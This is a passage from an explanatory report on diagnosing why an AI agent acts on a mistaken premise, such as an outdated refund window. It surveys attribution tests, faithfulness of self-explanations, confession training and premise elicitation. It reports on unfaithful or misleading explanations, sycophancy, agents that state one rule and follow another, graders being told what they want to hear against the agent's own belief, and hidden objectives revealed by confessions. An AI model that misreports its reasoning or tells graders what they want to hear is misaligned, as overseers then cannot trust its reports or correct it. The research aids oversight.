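The benchmark also doesn't show how StateWise would perform in ordinary use. Each task had a single planted defect, and simulated developers answered the questions. StateWise relied on prepared descriptions of which parts of an action could depend on memory and how to check them. In a deployed agent, most records may be correct, several may be wrong at once, and the person who knows the policy may be unavailable. The main comparison doesn't measure how often StateWise would stop or interrupt an agent whose records were all correct.

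### Two records that each suffice

Suppose the refund agent finds the 30-day window both in an old help page and in a note from an earlier session. If the tester removes only one of these records, the agent still finds the window in the other, and its decision on day 20 doesn't change. Neither record therefore counts as decision-critical, although together they cause the error.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured a similar effect in models answering questions about long documents, using facts that appeared more than once, for example in a chart and in a sentence about the chart. For each question a model had answered correctly, they covered one location of the fact and asked again, then covered every location they knew of. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when one location was covered but not when all the known locations were.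 There were only 25 to 32 questions per model, and the researchers made sure that each document excerpt contained a copy. The result shows how badly a test of single records can mislead when copies exist, but not how often agents have such copies.

The remedy is to find all the copies and change them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model check whether each candidate passage stated the same fact, then covered every passage it accepted. For three models, this had 78% of the effect of covering every known copy. Covering every passage that contained the same key words or numbers removed the answer at least as well, but covered three times the area, much of it unrelated. In a shop's documents, for example, a search for "30 days" might also match the time allowed for paying an invoice.

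If changing all the copies changes the decision, the tester still doesn't know which copy the agent used. This matters little for the repair, because the operator should correct them all. StateWise keeps conflicting records together for verification, but two wrong records that agree would not show up as a conflict.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, can divide responsibility between causes that interact. The tester removes the causes in every possible order and averages the difference that each one makes. Removing either the help page or the note makes no difference until the other is removed too, so each gets half the responsibility. Shah applied the method to the steps of an agent's run, using a simulated failure that required two steps to go wrong. The two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91. The method has been validated only on simulations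 of this kind. Ten records have 1,024 possible combinations, so in practice a tester can try only a sample.

### Random variation between runs

An agent's action can also change between runs even when nobody has changed a record. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Setting the temperature to zero did not prevent this.

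Suppose an agent pays day-20 requests 80% of the time, regardless of its notes. It pays in the original run. The tester then removes five irrelevant notes, one at a time, and reruns the agent once after each removal. Each rerun has a 20% chance of ending in a refusal, which would make the removed note look necessary for payment. The chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

The tester therefore needs repeated runs with both the original and the altered note. If the agent pays nine times in ten with the original and twice in ten with the altered one, the note probably matters. A difference of eight payments to seven would be weak evidence. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar control to test single steps in an agent's run. It replaces an action and lets the agent continue, then restarts the agent from the same point with its original action. Subtracting the second result from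 the first removes the effect of restarting and of any recovery the agent would have made anyway.

Retrieval can also vary between runs. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked a company's deployed documentation assistant 739 questions, ten times each. The assistant found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. If a tester deletes a note and lets the agent search again, the agent may act differently because it found different pages. StateWise avoids this by keeping the other retrieved records fixed. The tester then learns how the note affects the agent's behavior with those records, but the agent may find different ones next time.

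Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also fail to reproduce the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, the differences disappeared. The experiment involved no language model, and the final scores stayed the same throughout. Still, because reruns can agree with one another without reproducing the original conditions, a tester should also compare them with the original run.

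### Premises held in the weights

A tester can't delete a premise from a model's weights the way they can delete a note. If the agent learned in training that shops usually allow 30 days, it may fall back on that when the tester removes the help page. The page then looks irrelevant even if the agent had been using it, just as a record looks irrelevant if the agent can still read a duplicate.

Replacing a value works better than deleting it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested six open models that answered questions from retrieved passages. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers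 they could classify came from memory. Scores based on removing one passage at a time identified these answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67.

Another approach treats the weights as the source of whatever the passages don't explain. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a version that scores each of k passages by how much its removal lowers the log-probability of the response:

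sᵢ = log p(response | all passages) − log p(response | all passages except i).

The method ignores negative scores and converts the rest into shares of their total. It counts a passage with a share of at least 1/k as support and attributes the others mainly to the weights. But because 1/k is the average share, at least one passage must reach it if any score is positive, so the method would credit that passage even if removing it barely mattered.

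The choice of false value also affects the result. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, one model answered from memory 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. At first, they also left the original values in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. The largest model sometimes reported the false value, gave the one it remembered and objected to the source.

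For the refund agent, a tester could change the refund window in every document and note to a plausible but unusual number, such as 17 days, and then find the agent's cutoff. If the cutoff moves to day 17, the agent is following the altered text, since no other source is likely to contain that number. If it stays at day 30, the rule probably comes from the weights or from a copy of the old rule that the tester missed. Testing a different model with the same documents could help distinguish these two explanations, although models often share misconceptions.

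A model may know a common rule and still use the one in front of it, so asking the agent, without its documents, how long refund windows usually are isn't enough to show which rule it follows. One model in the study could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of its answers, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those.

When the rule comes from the weights, the operator has no record to repair. The operator can state the right window more prominently in the agent's instructions, but that may not be enough, since the agents in Devanathan and colleagues' airline test often broke a compensation rule that was in their files. After changing the instructions, the operator should run the day-20 request again.

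## Asking an agent to explain a decision

Testing the refund agent with varied requests can take dozens of runs. Asking it why it paid the day-20 request is quicker. If it replies, "The customer asked 20 days after delivery, and our refund window is 30 days," anyone who knows about the 14-day policy can see that the agent is using the wrong window.

This reply exposes the mistaken rule because it meets three conditions:

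- The agent reports the rule it used.
- It states the rule precisely enough for someone to check. "The request met our refund policy" would be too vague.
- The reader knows the right rule or looks it up.

### A faithful explanation of a wrong refund

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of an explanation. It is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. An explanation with both properties can still be incorrect if the rule it gives is not the policy in force or the facts it gives are not true.

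| Agent's explanation for paying on day 20 | Faithful? | Plausible? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is day 20, and our window is 30 days" | Yes | Yes | No, the window is 14 days |
| "The request met our refund policy" | Yes, but vague | Yes | No, the policy excludes day 20 |
| "This is day 12, and our window is 14 days" | No | Yes | No, the window is right but the day is wrong |

The explanation that mentions 30 days is faithful and plausible but wrong. It is still the most useful of the three, because the reader can compare its number with the policy. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's output is incorrect. If a refund agent's explanations were always faithful, it would still pay 1,200 mistaken refunds a month, but anyone who asked could find out which rule it was using.

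However, they doubt that models are often this faithful. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and they argue that it has no access to the process that produced its decision. They recommend treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate.

### How well explanations predict decisions

Some evidence suggests that models do report what drives their decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reasons that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains that the patient's age was important, an observer who reads this should be better at predicting the model's answer for a younger patient who is otherwise the same.

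The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most of the cases came from standard datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and staff turnover, and every question had two possible answers. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. Each saw the tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the gain as

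gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations remove 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, of the observers' errors. This gain ranged from 11% to 37% across all 18 models, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Some of this gain may not come from self-knowledge, because any sensible explanation of an answer might help an observer. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Models' own explanations seem to contain some information about their decisions that the substitutes lack, but the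 substitutes provided most of the benefit. Substitutes may be less useful when an agent follows an unusual rule.

About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

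A tester can use the same method on the refund agent. If the agent's explanation mentions a 30-day window, the tester can predict that the agent will pay on day 25 and refuse on day 35, and do a first check with two requests. The explanation might also suggest a rule the tester hadn't thought to check, such as treating headphones as final sale.

None of the models in the study was an agent applying a company's policy. The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, so the average is little help in predicting how faithful explanations of refund decisions would be.

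### What explanations leave out

An explanation can be accurate but leave out something important. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two decisions that a model might make inside an agent's workflow: matching a client with a financial advisor, and rating how risky a user's prompt is. Eight models made each decision and ranked the three factors that had influenced it most.

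The researchers then measured each factor's influence in two ways. First, they changed the factor and checked whether the decision changed. Second, they kept the factor, hid or removed the other changeable information, and checked whether the decision stayed the same. The models' rankings agreed only partly with the results. For advisors, the average correlation was about 0.35 on both measures, where 1 is perfect agreement. For risk ratings, it was 0.43 on the first measure and 0.58 on the second.

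In 57.6% of the advisor recommendations, changing a factor the model hadn't named altered the decision more often than changing at least one of the factors it had named. The same was true of 25.8% of the risk ratings. Part of this difference is probably because each client profile had 15 unnamed factors that could have a larger effect than a named one, while each risk-rating prompt contained only three or four risks in total.

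When GPT-5.4 used more reasoning, it omitted fewer of the factors that could preserve a decision on their own from its explanations. In advisor recommendations, the share of responses with such an omission fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. Its ranking of the factors it did name improved less steadily.

An omission in an agent's explanation can lead an operator to fix the wrong rule. For example, a refund agent might have a hidden exception that makes it pay late requests only from long-standing customers. If its explanation of a payment mentions the refund window but not the customer's history, the operator may correct the window and leave the exception in place.

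### Explanations that change with the wording

How an operator phrases the question can also affect the answer. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 ways of asking for the three factors. When models could name factors in their own words, the rankings varied a lot between repeated queries. When they had to choose from a fixed list, a measure of this instability fell from 0.929 to 0.235 for advisors and from 0.858 to 0.240 for risk ratings. The researchers warn that greater stability doesn't make the explanations more faithful, because a model can repeat a wrong ranking every time.

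Wording elsewhere in an agent's instructions can also affect what it reports about itself. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, asked four models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each tool call, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 to 7. One tool had no effect on the task but was described as clearing "processing strain". After models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although they were no closer to succeeding. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. In two of the four models, an instruction to ignore such language did not suppress the effect.

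These were ratings of a supposed internal state. A report of a refund window may be more stable because it refers to something definite, but an operator should still avoid suggesting the answer. An agent asked "Did you apply the 14-day window?" may say yes because the question supplied the number. Asking "Which window did you apply?" avoids this problem.

### Stating one rule and following another

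An agent can also state the correct rule and then not follow it. The poker agent described earlier wrote out a rule that called for a raise, then declined to raise because its hand had only "marginal strength". *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* locates this failure by comparing each step of the agent's reasoning with the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from the decision it had announced in only 0.7% of cases. This failure happened earlier, between the rule and the decision. Misapplied rules made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

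A reviewer who asked this agent only for its rule would get the right one and find nothing wrong. But the agent had also written down its two numbers, and anyone who applied the rule to them would see, without knowing anything about poker, that the decision didn't follow. The agent's remark about marginal strength was a hint of the real reason. It therefore helps to ask for the facts as well as the rule, and to work through the decision again.

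This check doesn't help with the refund agent, whose decision follows from its rule because 20 is less than 30. The study's remedy wouldn't help either. Telling the poker agent to apply its rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, but a refund agent given the same instruction would still apply the 30-day rule.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Developers may be able to train models to give more faithful explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two small models by inserting a word or phrase into a question and checking whether the answer changed. In their example, a model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the sentence says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers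 that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly".

The training rewarded a model for mentioning the insertion when it had changed the answer and omitting it otherwise. The researchers scored faithfulness as the correlation between the insertion's influence on the answer and the model's mention of it. The score rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a type of question that was not in the training. Always or never mentioning the insertion would score zero, so neither pattern can explain the improvement.

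A second experiment tested whether models that can identify an influence on their answers also report it. The researchers trained models to predict which insertions would change their answers, and the predictions became about as accurate as the explanations in the main experiment. But when these models explained their answers, they still had trouble mentioning the insertions they had correctly identified.

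The training carried over poorly between types of insertion. Models that had learned to report random words mostly did not learn to report phrases expressing the user's opinion, and vice versa. It is even less clear whether the training would help an agent report a rule that isn't in its input. If the 30-day window comes from the model's weights, the input contains no inserted phrase for the agent to report.

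### How readers respond to explanations

Readers still need to check an explanation, even when it is faithful and precise. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people were asked to answer difficult factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. The experiment varied whether the system's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

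| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When the AI was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of people said they were likely to ask one after seeing only the answer, compared with 27.6% after also seeing an explanation.

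Sources had a better effect, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. People also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when it did not). One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so other features of those three questions may account for some of the difference.

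A refund agent that consistently applies a mistaken rule gives its readers no such contradiction. Its day count, 30-day window and decision are consistent with each other, and last week's explanations gave the same window. The agent may also have a source that supports it. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, so a reader who followed one could often find that the AI was wrong. A reader who follows the refund agent's link finds the old help page, which also gives 30 days. The Air Canada chatbot's mistake was easier to catch because the chatbot linked to a page with the correct rule.

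In the experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in general, so clicking may not explain the whole difference.

Kim and colleagues cite a smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024), with 16 people per condition, which also found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers and that contradictions could reduce this reliance. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found weak evidence of the same increase when they showed people AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong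 ones from 54.2% to 58.0%. Each condition had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the second increase amounts to about four judgements in a hundred and could be chance.

Palod and colleagues also tried explanations that gave arguments both for and against the answer. Acceptance of wrong answers fell to 46.9%, while acceptance of right ones was 67.7%, still higher than with no explanation. A refund agent could similarly give the best argument against its decision. This would help if it answered "the policy may have changed since this page was written", but an agent that treats its document as current may not produce that argument.

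### When an explanation does help readers catch errors

Explanations can make people better at judging an AI's answers, instead of more credulous. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI system that was right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer found the right one 27.5% of the time, while people who also saw its explanation did so 47.5% of the time. People who saw explanations also agreed with more of the AI's right answers.

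The researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people who saw explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors. This was the lowest rate of the four types of help, though the differences between the types weren't statistically significant.

The logic questions may have been different because each contained everything needed to answer it, so a reader could check each step of the explanation against the text and spot a bad inference. A reader can't check a refund explanation this way, because they need another source to know whether the refund window is 14 days or 30.

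*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for this. The study measured how well a model's justification helps a reader judge whether its answer is right. Most of the readers were other language models. Rewriting justifications in a different style didn't help, nor did adding wording that expressed a suitable level of confidence. On factual questions, adding the results of outside fact-checking made justifications more useful.

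Comparing the justification with other attempts by the same model and pointing out where they disagreed also helped on mathematics problems. But the refund agent would give the same window on every attempt, so there would be no disagreement to point out.

Better models may not make errors easier to spot. The most accurate models in the study tended to give the least useful justifications, and the gap came mostly from their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training models on people's preferences makes their justifications more fluent even when the answers are wrong, and removes clues that a reader might otherwise notice.

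### Asking an agent to admit its errors

An operator could also ask the agent directly whether it made any mistakes. In December 2025, OpenAI described training models to write a separate "confession" after their main answer. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession was separate from the reward for doing the task well, and the confessions missed little of the models' misbehaviour. Models trained with another method to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

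Such training could help reveal deliberate breaches, because an agent that knowingly breaks the 14-day rule can confess to it. But when the agent with the 30-day rule looks for a mistake, it compares 20 days with 30, concludes that the payment was allowed, and sincerely answers that it made none.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this distinction precise. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the agent considers most likely to be true. In symbols, an answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

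Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes),

where the probabilities are the agent's own. Suppose the refund agent gives a 90% probability to a 30-day window and 10% to a 14-day one. "30 days" is then its honest answer, and "14 days" is the truthful one. Training the agent to be more honest would only make it more likely to say 30.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, an agent's honest answers are also truthful if the agent is capable enough and in a position to work out the right answer. An agent that has only the old help page isn't in that position, because it would first have to find the new policy and has no particular reason to look for it.

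Training can also go wrong when the people grading the answers share the mistake. Another of their theorems shows that when graders' errors follow a pattern the agent can learn, an agent that performs optimally under that grading gives the answers the graders would approve, even when it believes something else. If the shop's graders still use the 30-day document, they will reward "30 days" even from an agent that has found the new policy.

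It is also hard to know what to conclude when an agent doesn't admit a mistake. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for correct solutions. The 20 versions solved similar shares of the puzzles, between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Small differences in how the computers rounded numbers during training were enough to cause this variation.

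Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before an admission also made admissions more frequent. The researchers note that their results don't show whether a model that didn't admit an error had missed it or had noticed it without reporting it. OpenAI's method rewards admissions directly, which this training did not, so its confessions may be more dependable. Still, two versions of an agent with similar accuracy may not be equally likely to admit errors.

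An eloquent admission isn't strong evidence either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing. The researchers then told them the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. In 603 sessions, the models blamed the text or the set-up only four times. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical and often described its own reasoning as stereotyping, but the stereotypes also influenced it most. The models didn't get to try again, so the study doesn't show whether the self-criticism would have improved their answers.

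An operator who tells the refund agent that it was wrong may likewise get a fluent account of its carelessness. The agent might say that it miscounted the days or rushed through the policy, when it counted correctly and read the document it had. Kim and colleagues also point out that language models often change their answers when challenged, so an operator who presses hard enough might get an apology for a correct refund.

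### Asking for the rule, its source and its date

It is more useful to ask the agent for details that someone can check, for example: "State the rule you applied, including any time limit. Name the document or note it came from, and give the date that version took effect. If you have no source, say so."

The reader can compare the time limit with the current policy, and the source shows where the operator may need to make a correction. The date can help even a reader who doesn't know the right window, since seeing that the agent's policy took effect two years ago is a reason to ask whether there is a newer one. "The request is within our refund window" wouldn't prompt that question because it leaves out the date.

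The evidence for this wording is only indirect. All 13 formats that Pawar and colleagues compared required three ranked factors, so their experiment doesn't show how well agents report a rule's source or date. It does suggest that requesting specific items makes answers easier to compare. The poker study supports using labelled lines for the rule, the facts and the decision. When a program inferred Haiku's decision from its free-form reasoning, the result didn't match the agent's action in 26.4% of cases. With a labelled decision, this fell to 0.7%. Most of the apparent mismatches had come from the program misreading the text.

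An operator could also ask the agent for the source and date first and the reasoning afterwards. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations, because a satisfying explanation may make people less inclined to check.

The agent could still name a document it didn't use. If its 30-day window came from training, a faithful answer would be that it has no source, but it might cite the refund policy because such a rule would normally be there. The operator can compare the answer with the log of documents the agent retrieved. If the log shows no refund policy, or one that gives 14 days, the agent named the wrong source and the operator should look for the rule elsewhere.

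## Asking an agent to state its premises before it acts

Before an agent issues a refund, an operator can ask it to draft its decision and list the rules and facts the decision depends on. The agent then makes the payment only after someone has had a chance to check the list. We can call this premise elicitation. For the day-20 request, the operator might write: "Before you issue this refund, list every rule and fact that must be true for it to be correct." A useful answer would include "the parcel arrived on 3 May", "the customer asked on 23 May" and "our refund window is 30 days".

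| Method | When it happens | Example | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | After the decision | The operator asks, "Why did you pay this?" | The agent reports what drove the decision |
| Clarifying question | Before the decision | The agent asks, "Which refund window applies?" | The agent notices that it doesn't know |
| Premise elicitation | Between the draft and the action | The operator asks, "What must be true for this payment to be correct?" | The agent puts the mistaken premise on its list |

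The refund agent won't ask about the refund window, because its help page already gives an answer. But it can still list "30 days" as a premise, and a reader who knows the policy can then spot the error. The list can also include a premise the model learned in training, which StateWise can't test.

A premise the agent lists may be false, or it may not affect what the agent does. If the agent writes "our refund window is 30 days," the operator can look up the policy to check whether that's true. To check whether the premise affects the agent's actions, the operator can change the window to 14 days in a test case and run the request again.

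### Assumptions behind code and requirements

Most of the evidence on listing premises comes from software. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that lists the assumptions in code that a language model has written. Something counts as an assumption if the user's request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the request but change what the code does on at least one input.

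In one example, a user asks for a program to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The model's seven lines of code include four choices that the user never mentioned.

| What the code does | A realistic alternative |
|---|---|
| Returns the positions of the two numbers | Return the numbers themselves |
| Stops at the first pair that works | Look for every pair |
| Returns an empty list if no pair works | Report an error |
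| Uses extra memory to run faster | Compare every pair, which is slower |

To produce such a list, the tool gives a model the user's request and the code, and prompts it to "List every design decision in the code that is NOT required" and name an alternative for each. The model records each assumption with a description, a category such as security or error handling, a reason, the alternatives, and ratings of confidence and severity. The paper describes the tool as generating code and assumptions together, but the model that lists the assumptions works from finished code. A refund agent could similarly draft a decision and then list its premises. The operator could use the alternatives to choose test cases. If the agent gave "14 days" as the alternative to its 30-day window, the operator could test a request on day 20.

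GPT-4o compiled the reference list of 676 assumptions for the benchmark's 180 tasks, with a mean of 3.8 per task and a minimum of two. Two developers, one of them Wu, reviewed the 111 entries for 30 of the tasks and kept 109. Their review suggests that the listed assumptions are real, but not that the list is complete, because they judged only what GPT-4o had included.

Wu then measured how well other models could reproduce the list. Precision is the share of a model's entries that match the reference list, recall is the share of the reference list that the model finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Two open models working together had a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.82. For these scores, an entry only had to belong to the right category to count as a match. When it also had to describe the same decision, F1 fell to 0.66. Models sometimes listed assumptions that weren't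 in the code, such as a login token expiring after an hour.

*HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) applies a similar method to software requirements, the sentences that describe what a program should do. The system looks for vague words in a requirement, and for each one a language model writes the hidden assumption, the risk if it is wrong, and a question for the analyst. Given "Doctors can update patient records quickly", the system lists the assumption that updates take less than 500 milliseconds under normal clinical use, and asks what response time counts as quick. The analyst chooses or writes an answer, and the system puts it into the requirement.

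The researchers built a collection of 312 requirements with 847 assumptions and held back part of it for testing. A language model helped to write the list of assumptions, and a prediction counted as correct if enough of its wording overlapped with an entry. HiddenLens had a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.79, compared with an F1 of 0.62 for a language model without the search for vague words or any worked examples. Singh and colleagues describe a plan for practitioners to rate the assumptions from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity and usefulness, but they don't report the ratings.

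The 500-millisecond figure also shows a weakness of asking for assumptions. Elsewhere in the paper, the system takes "quickly" in a nearly identical sentence to mean less than two seconds, and neither number appears in the requirement. A model asked for assumptions can make up plausible ones, so its list may include premises that no decision depended on.

If the refund agent had read its 30-day window in a help page, neither tool would be likely to list it, because both look for what a text leaves out and the help page states the window. HiddenLens returns a requirement unchanged if it finds no vague words, and "within 30 days of delivery" isn't vague. An operator who borrows these prompts should therefore ask for everything the decision depends on, including what the documents already state.

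### Filling the gap in an argument

An argument with an unstated premise is an enthymeme. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives the example of someone who concludes from a forecast of rain that you should take an umbrella. The forecast (r) doesn't entail the advice (u) until we add the premise that you should take an umbrella if the forecast predicts rain (r → u).

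Their system asks a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, for one to three short steps that lead from the stated premise to the conclusion. Other programs translate the sentences into logical formulas, treat phrases with similar meanings as equivalent, and check whether the conclusion follows. The researchers tried this on 250 items from a collection of short stories and 250 from a collection of everyday arguments.

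| Premise added | Conclusion follows (stories) | Conclusion follows (arguments) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28% |
| The correct premise from the dataset | 52% | 29% |
| One generated step | 62% | 48% |
| Two generated steps | 66% | 50% |
| Three generated steps | 72% | 56% |

The generated steps helped, but the model was given the conclusion it had to reach. The correct premises from the datasets made almost no difference, which suggests that the logical check misses many sound arguments. The check would probably raise many false alarms if a shop used it on refunds.

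The experiment also doesn't show that a generated premise is the one the arguer relied on. A 30-day window, a 45-day window and an exception for loyal customers would each fill the gap between "the customer asked on day 20" and "pay the refund". Still, unlike asking for assumptions, looking for a gap doesn't require the agent to think that the window is worth mentioning. A list with two dates and no time limit is visibly incomplete, because the dates alone don't imply a payment.

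### When the agent leaves out the window

Suppose the open prompt produces this list: the parcel arrived on 3 May, the customer asked on 23 May, the item isn't final sale, and the shop hasn't refunded the order. All four are true, so a reviewer could check them against the shop's records and approve the payment. The agent has left out the 30-day window because it treats it as settled, much as a person listing their assumptions wouldn't mention that a week has seven days.

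A fixed form makes it harder for the agent to leave out the rule, because the agent has to write something in the space for it. The form can cover the same details that an operator would want in an explanation, but the agent fills it in before the payment goes out.

| Field | If the window came from the old help page | If the window came from training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, including any time limit | Refunds within 30 days of delivery | Refunds within 30 days of delivery |
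| Source | Help page on returns | None |
| Version | 3 | None |
| Date it took effect | 1 March 2024 | Unknown |

These answers assume that the agent fills in the form accurately. An operator could have the system hold any payment whose form gives no source, and compare the dates on the other forms with the current policy. Reading the forms needn't take long, because the refund agent would write the same rule on all 10,000 forms each month. A program could group them, and a person could check the rule once.

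Wu provides some evidence for using a form. In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, the form, a prompt with fixed records, had an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.41 for a prompt that only asked for a list of assumptions. A prompt that asked the model what it would clarify before coding scored 0.37, because the model raised hypothetical questions instead of identifying the choices in the code. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning did almost as well as the form, at 0.56. The benchmark also used the form's categories for scoring, which may have given the form an advantage. Fixed lists also gave steadier answers in the experiments on explanations.

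None of these studies asked an agent that applies a company's policy to list its premises before acting, so we don't know how often such an agent would leave its refund window out of an open list, or how often it would report the window correctly on a form.

As with an explanation, the agent may name a source it didn't use. The form also covers only what its designer thought of. If it has no field for the product list, it won't reveal that the agent wrongly treats one model of headphones as final sale. An operator can reduce this problem by adding an open question at the end and having a program work out the decision from the form alone. If the program can't reach the agent's decision, the agent has left something out or hasn't followed the rule it wrote down.

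### Assumptions about the user

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) listed models' assumptions and also tested whether changing one changes a model's behaviour. They studied social sycophancy, the tendency of language models to affirm users who ask, for example, whether they were in the wrong. They suspected that models assume these users want reassurance.

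They asked models for assumptions in two ways. In the open version, they asked for three possible descriptions of the user, with a probability for each. When a user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a 50% probability to annoyance at exclusive rules, 30% to seeking justification and 20% to rebellion against norms. In the structured version, they asked for scores from 0 to 1 on nine fixed questions, such as how far the user was seeking validation or information.

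Annotators found the open descriptions fairly accurate. For each of 90 messages, they saw three of a model's descriptions, picked the best and rated it from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.3 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. But they picked the description that the model had ranked as most likely only a little over 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the structured questions, the best models' scores matched people's judgements with an AUROC of about 0.72.

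To change an assumption, the researchers found a direction in a Llama model's activations that predicted one of the scores, such as the score for seeking emotional support, and shifted the activations along it while the model wrote its reply. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted support made the replies more validating, and weakening it made them less so. Unexpectedly, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the replies more evasive, so it isn't safe to infer a premise's effect from its wording.

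Shifting these assumptions had little effect on factual errors, such as agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a trivia question or failing to correct a false belief about cancer. The researchers suggest that a different assumption about the user can't make up for missing knowledge. They also warn that the directions may capture features of language that accompany an assumption rather than the assumption itself. Changing what the refund agent assumes about the customer might make it stricter or more lenient, but wouldn't update its refund window to 14 days.

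The assumption that users want reassurance may be a mistaken premise from training. For 48 messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance, people expected comfort or encouragement 94% of the time when the message was for another person, but 58% when it was for an AI system. The models' assumptions resembled what people expect of one another, and Cheng and colleagues think this is because the models learned from conversations between people.

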